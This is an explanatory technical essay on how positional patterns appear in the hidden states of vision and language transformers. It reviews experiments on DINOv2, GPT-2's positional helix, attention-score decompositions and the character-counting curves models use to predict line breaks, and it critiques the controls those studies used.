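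Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, found grid-like patterns in the maps of several widely used models, including DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns from images and captions. They traced the patterns to positional embeddings in three ways. When they gave DINOv2 zeros instead of an image, its output still showed similar patterns. A version of DINOv2 trained without positional embeddings didn't show the patterns. In a video, the patterns stayed in roughly the same places in the frame while the scene changed.

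The zero-input test is like running a language model on random tokens, and the video test is like comparing different texts at the same position. Together with the retrained model, these tests are stronger evidence than most of what exists for text models, which researchers have seldom retrained to test this.

To remove the patterns, Yang and colleagues split the hidden states of an image into

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{\text{pos}}) + h(x, E_{\text{pos}}),$$

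where $f$ depends on the image, $g$ on the position and $h$ on both. This resembles Song and Zhong's decomposition, but the method of estimating the parts is different. It takes many crops of the same image, resized and sometimes mirrored. A dog's ear appears at a different place on the grid in each crop, whereas a positional pattern stays where it is. Two small networks learn the two parts, one from coordinates in the original image and the other from coordinates on the grid. In the second half of training, the positional part stays fixed and a third network learns the remainder.

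Doing this for every image is slow, so the researchers used 10,000 cleaned examples to train a single transformer layer that cleans new images in one step. They then measured how strongly the features depend on grid position, on a scale from 0 to 1 that also captures nonlinear relationships:

| Model | Original features | Cleaned features | Positional part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
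| DeiT-III | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.54 |

The researchers caution that there is no ground truth to compare these numbers with. In photographs the sky is usually at the top and the main object near the middle, so even perfect features would depend somewhat on position, and the ideal value would not be zero.

Cleaning also made the features more useful, evidently because the patterns had been obscuring information already in them. On a standard test of labelling every pixel in an image, cleaning raised DINOv2's score from 83.6 to 84.8 and DeiT-III's from 70.6 to 73.4. On a test of finding objects without any labels, it raised DINOv2's score from 30.8 to 58.0.

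Part of the gain comes from combining many crops of each image rather than from removing position. In a separate test, the original DINOv2 features scored 65.4. Combining crops without modelling a positional part raised the score to 67.8, and the full method raised it to 70.9. Combining crops therefore accounted for over 40 per cent of the improvement.

In depth estimation, EVA-02 improved clearly, but DeiT-III got slightly worse. Position may be a real clue to depth, because the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows the nearest part of the floor.

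### Does the map of an object survive without position?

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) made colour maps of DINOv2 in which the colours change smoothly from patch to patch and follow the outlines of objects. They wondered whether the smoothness simply came from position, since neighbouring patches have similar positions.

Their version of DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches and adds five tokens, one that summarises the image and four "registers" that belong to no patch. They collected hidden states for a million images and looked for positional directions in each layer in two ways. They averaged the hidden states at each grid position over all images, as Song and Zhong do for text, and they also trained a linear classifier to predict a patch's position and used its weights. The two methods gave similar results, and the researchers continued with the classifier.

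Up to layer 8, the classifier could identify a patch's exact position almost perfectly. After that, its accuracy collapsed, and the positional directions shrank from many dimensions to two. These two resemble horizontal and vertical coordinates, which show roughly where a patch is but not its exact position.

The researchers then compared these directions with the principal components of single images. Position matched middle components, typically the third to the fifth, rather than the two strongest. They then projected the positional directions out of the hidden states and redrew the colour map. The map was still smooth and followed the object, so they concluded that the structure reflects the content of the image rather than token position.

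The conclusion is plausible, but Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this last check was qualitative, and the published example is a single picture of a rabbit. One map isn't enough to tell how much of the smoothness disappeared. A stronger test would measure how similar neighbouring patches are before and after the projection, over thousands of images. It would also compare neighbours within an object with neighbours on either side of its outline, because smoothness alone is weak evidence of meaning when adjacent patches, such as two patches of fur, already look alike.

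The projection may not have removed position as completely as the researchers claim. A classifier's weights are the directions that help most in telling positions apart, but the average hidden states at those positions may also differ along other directions. Removing the classifier's directions can therefore leave some of the differences between averages in place. The two methods gave similar dimension counts, but they may still have found different directions. A simple check would be to subtract the average hidden state at each grid position and redraw the map.

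They also argue that the smooth shapes must be genuine because PCA is linear and can't create curvature. They are right about PCA, but a random walk also has a genuine curve in the full space, and that curve has no meaning.

The finding that position matches the third component deserves more attention, because a colour map shows three components. In an average image, one of the three colours could therefore partly follow position, even if the rabbit's outline comes from the other two.

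The two studies of DINOv2 don't contradict each other. Yang's team looked for a fine grid pattern, which can spoil a map of object outlines even when its variance is small, and ran most of their tests on a version of the model without registers. Fel's team used a version with registers, in which Yang's team had found only weak patterns. But their accounts of the deep layers differ. In Yang's decomposition the positional patterns become finer with depth, while in Fel's analysis they flatten into a smooth sheet. Running both analyses on DINOv2 with and without registers would show whether the registers account for the difference.

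## When is the positional pattern itself something the model uses?

A curve of token positions that misleads readers about meaning can still be part of the model's computation. GPT-2 needs information about token order to copy a phrase, and the helix in its hidden states could be one source of it.

A plot of embeddings can't show whether the model uses a positional pattern. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and every later weight on the second one is zero. The second coordinate could increase steadily with position, and a classifier could read position from it without error, yet changing it would never change the output. Finding out whether a model uses a pattern requires altering the pattern while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

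### Averaging away the helix in GPT-2

Adam Yedidia tested whether *previous-token heads*, attention heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one, work by locating the current token on the helix of positional embeddings and attending one step back. He averaged the rows of GPT-2 small's positional embedding table in groups of 5 or 10, so that all positions in a group had the same vector. A head that relied on the table alone could then no longer distinguish token 42 from token 43.

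Almost nothing changed. On a prompt where GPT-2 had to repeat a word from earlier in the text, it still gave the right word a probability above 99 per cent. The main previous-token heads (head 2 in layer 2, head 3 in layer 3 and head 11 in layer 4, counting from 0) kept their attention patterns. Groups of 20 also did little harm. Performance started to break down only with groups of around 50 or 100.

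The helix may still matter to GPT-2, which also gets position information from the causal mask. Yedidia's next experiments suggest that early layers use the mask to restore the missing detail. Stopping every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupted the pattern of head 11 in layer 4, even though the table was intact.

Yedidia then looked for position in the hidden states. A prompt that repeats one word 1,024 times gives hidden states that differ only by position, at least in a model that adds positional vectors. After subtracting their average, Yedidia found another helix at layer 2. It follows a different path from the helix in the table but lies in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace, with angles of 8, 9 and 10 degrees between the two subspaces. Averaging the new helix in groups of 10 badly damaged head 2 in layer 2. The same averaging just before head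 11 in layer 4 had little effect, because that head mostly combines signals that earlier heads have written into the hidden states.

So GPT-2 needs only a coarse version of the helix in its table, while some early heads need a finely detailed helix in the hidden states. Most of this evidence comes from judging attention patterns on single prompts by eye, and a count over many prompts would be better. Still, the two averaging tests show that a null result can mislead when a model has a backup.

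In head 2 of layer 2, one of the early heads, the scores before the softmax rise steadily towards later tokens, with a dip at the current token. The mask removes the later tokens and the dip rules out the current one, so the previous token scores highest. On a ring of radius $r$ with an angle $\omega$ between neighbours, a steadily rising score corresponds to $r^2\sin(\omega(j-i))$ rather than the more obvious cosine, which peaks at the previous token. With eight turns over 1,024 positions, the sine scores of neighbouring tokens near the current one differ by about $0.049\,r^2$, compared with only $0.0012\,r^2$ at the peak of the cosine, so the sine tolerates about 40 times as much noise. However, the sine works only for nearby tokens. It reaches its maximum three quarters of a turn back, or 96 tokens, so another part of the code has to lower the scores there.

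A penalty on the current token weakens the argument that a head needs a curved positional code to look back one token, because a straight line would be enough with that penalty. The drawback is that the penalty applies to any token that resembles the current one, so when the same word occurs twice in a row, the head also attends less to the previous token.

Yedidia also tested whether head 11 in layer 4 affects GPT-2's predictions. Before the intervention, GPT-2 gave a 99 per cent probability to copying "turtle". After Yedidia redirected the head's attention and doubled its output, "pirate" got 65 per cent and "turtle" 26 per cent. Redirecting the attention alone made little difference, probably because later layers also read the output of the earlier previous-token heads.

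### Splitting the attention scores

Song and Zhong offer a way to see which heads depend on position without changing the model. Write each hidden state as its positional mean plus everything else, $u = \mathrm{ctx} + \mathrm{resid}$, and leave out the overall average. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ then has four terms:

$$h_i^\top W h_j = \underbrace{\mathrm{pos}_i^\top W\,\mathrm{pos}_j}_{\text{position–position}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{pos}_i^\top W u_j + u_i^\top W\,\mathrm{pos}_j}_{\text{position–content}} + \underbrace{u_i^\top W u_j}_{\text{content–content}}.$$

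The expansion used for the first layer works at any depth if positional means replace the positional embeddings. Plotting its terms separately shows which of them produces a head's attention pattern.

In more than 43 per cent of GPT-2's heads, the position–position term is highest at the current token for over 80 per cent of positions. Song and Zhong take this as evidence that smooth positional means help heads attend to nearby tokens. It also fits what Yedidia saw in the early previous-token heads, where a score that rises towards the current token is combined with a penalty for matching that token.

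The 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. A score that rises along the text always peaks at the current token, since the head can't attend to later tokens. If the score rises by 0.001 per token, the current token gets only about 10 per cent more weight than one 100 places back, so the head's attention is hardly local. And if smooth scores were as likely to fall as to rise, about half of all heads would pass the test by chance. The count also depends on adding the overall average back to the positional means, which Song and Zhong did because more heads passed that way.

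The split is more informative for *induction heads*. These heads continue repeated patterns. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier in the text, an induction head at the next "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and makes it the likely next word. In the examples that Song and Zhong plotted, attention to an identical token, or to the token after it, came from the content–content term, while attention to neighbours came mostly from the position–position term. Induction heads therefore seem to work by matching words rather than by using fixed distances.

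These results describe only the size of the terms, and a large term can still be redundant, as averaging GPT-2's table showed. Deleting one term from a head's scores and running the rest of the model would test that term's role directly, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

### Counting characters to break a line

The most thorough study of a model using a positional curve concerns position within a line, measured in characters rather than tokens. Many documents in training data, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines wrapped at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model needs the number of characters already in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. None of these numbers appears in the input, which is only a list of tokens.

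Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their employer Anthropic, does this. They first tried to find the count with simple classifiers, but failed because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They made progress with an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features drive a particular prediction. A feature here is a direction in the hidden states that an automatic method has picked out. On one prompt, two active features seemed to respond to a token's position in the line, one between 35 and 55 characters and the other between 45 and 65. A systematic search found ten such features, with overlapping ranges that widen towards the end of the line.

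Overlapping ranges suggested a continuous curve. The team took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks, wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged the layer-2 hidden states for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. Positional means are computed the same way, but by number of tokens since the start of the text. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance between the 150 averages, and the first three showed a helix-like curve.

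The shape alone was weak evidence that the model used the pattern. Gurnee and colleagues took points on a circle, made each similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest, and compressed them into five dimensions. The resulting curve had similar ripples. Any model that represents many ordered values in a few dimensions could produce such a curve, whatever it does with them afterwards.

Their case for use rests on what happened when they intervened:

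- They deleted the leading directions of the curve from the hidden states in one early layer. Prediction got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Deleting equally many random directions served as the control.
- They replaced the count. In a prompt wrapped at 50 characters, the last line had reached 42 and the next word was "aluminum", which doesn't fit. They changed the hidden state $h$ to $h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$, where $\mu_c$ is the average for count $c$, in three neighbouring early layers and for the last two tokens. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the curve.
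- They did the same with a second curve, for the number of characters *remaining*, and could again steer the prediction.

Replacing one count with another gives stronger evidence than deleting directions. Deletion can do harm by removing other information that shares those directions, a risk that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge but consider small here. Replacement keeps the hidden state similar to that of an ordinary token, and the theory predicts which way the output should move.

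They also found how the model uses the curve. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a slight offset, with a similar curve for line width. These heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the count is just below the width. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. This kind of rotation had only been assumed in earlier arguments about ring-shaped codes.

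This account led to a test that changed the input. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt drew their attention away and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and the disruption was correlated with how far the heads' attention had moved. An explanation merely fitted to a plot would have been unlikely to predict this.

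### Replications in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders had to look for the curve in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often a model predicted a line break where one was due, how well a linear regression on its hidden states recovered the character count, and how much of the variance between the averages lay in three components.

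| Model | Line breaks predicted | Count recovered ($R^2$, best layer) | Variance in top 3 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 (layer 11) | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 (layer 5) | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 (layer 6) | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 (layer 3) | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 (layer 6) | 79% |

GPT-2 has the best-known helix of token positions, but it is the worst at this task, which involves counting characters since the last line break. Knowing that a token is the 300th in the text helps little with that count.

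The two Pythia models show why a plot or a regression isn't enough to establish that a model uses a positional pattern. The count is about equally easy to recover from both models, and the averages lie in three dimensions in both, but the larger model predicts nearly twice as many line breaks. T-Tech rightly call their regressions correlational rather than causal.

Their evidence for a rotation is also weaker than it looks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the averages turn steadily around the centre of the first two components, with a fitted period of about 155 characters, almost exactly the line width. The average step of 1.94 degrees adds up to about 290 degrees from the first count to the last, only slightly more than the maximum of 270 for an ordinary arch. Wrapping the text at 100 characters would help distinguish a periodic code from an arch, because the code would keep its period of 155 while the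 arch would shrink to fit the shorter line.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran the missing intervention on Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 5, three components captured 96.8 per cent of the variance between the averages. Deleting these three directions sharply increased the error in placing line breaks at every width tested, whereas deleting three random directions had no effect. This is a weak control, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average less than a thousandth of the variance. A fairer control would delete three directions that have as much variance as the curve but are unrelated to the count.

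In the same paper, Llama's line breaks missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. Ordinary fine-tuning with a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, reduced this error to 4.6. Todd and colleagues then trained another LoRA only to move the layer-5 hidden states closer to an ideal helix, without ever scoring its line breaks, and the error still fell to 7.3.

When the team copied only the improved helix coordinates from either fine-tuned model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Ordinary fine-tuning had barely improved the helix's shape, raising the share of variance that an ideal helix captures from 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after training on the shape. Most of the improvement in counting must therefore come from changes outside those three coordinates. Todd and colleagues read their results as support for the original account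 of the mechanism. I would put more weight on the deletion, which suggests that Llama depends on these directions, than on the training, which also changed other things.

Other curves have passed similar tests. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models place whole numbers on a helix. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) recounts that swapping hidden states between prompts confirmed that the models use this helix to add and subtract. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving hidden states gradually along curves for colour and temperature changed the models' answers smoothly. Staying on the curve matters in such experiments because a straight line between two distant points on a helix passes through regions where the model's own hidden states never lie, and the model's behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally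 works.

### What a correction can delete

Subtracting the positional means before plotting is sensible when the goal is to see topics, but it removes the pattern needed to study how GPT-2 finds the previous token. The helix that Yedidia found at layer 2 is essentially a set of positional means, so the corrected plot would show none of what the early previous-token heads use.

With character counts, the damage is harder to notice because it is uneven. Suppose every text starts at the beginning of a line and wraps at 50 characters, and tokens average 4.5 characters with a standard deviation of 2.5. In the first line, token position almost determines the character count, so the positional means contain most of the counting curve and subtracting them removes it. This link weakens as differences in token length add up. After about 33 tokens, or three lines, the count at a given position has a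 standard deviation of about 14 characters, as much as if it were spread evenly over the line. After that, the positional means contain almost none of the curve, so subtracting them leaves it in place.

A corrected plot would then show first-line tokens bunched together and later tokens spread along a curve. A reader might well conclude that the model starts counting only in the fourth line. Starting each text at a random point within a line avoids this problem, because token position then carries no information about the count.

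The tests for position can fail here too. Across many lines, the counting curve has almost no relation to the token's place in the text, so colouring the points by token position would show no order and $R^2$ would be close to zero. Someone relying only on these tests would rule out position and start looking for a theme. Gurnee and colleagues also found similar curves for the row and column of a cell in a table. It is worth colouring a plot by position in the line, sentence, paragraph or table before deciding that a curve reflects content.

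The positional part is also worth plotting separately, since it may be the more interesting half. Subtracting it from saved vectors only changes the plot, but subtracting it at layer 2 while GPT-2 is running would show whether the previous-token heads still attend to the previous token without it.
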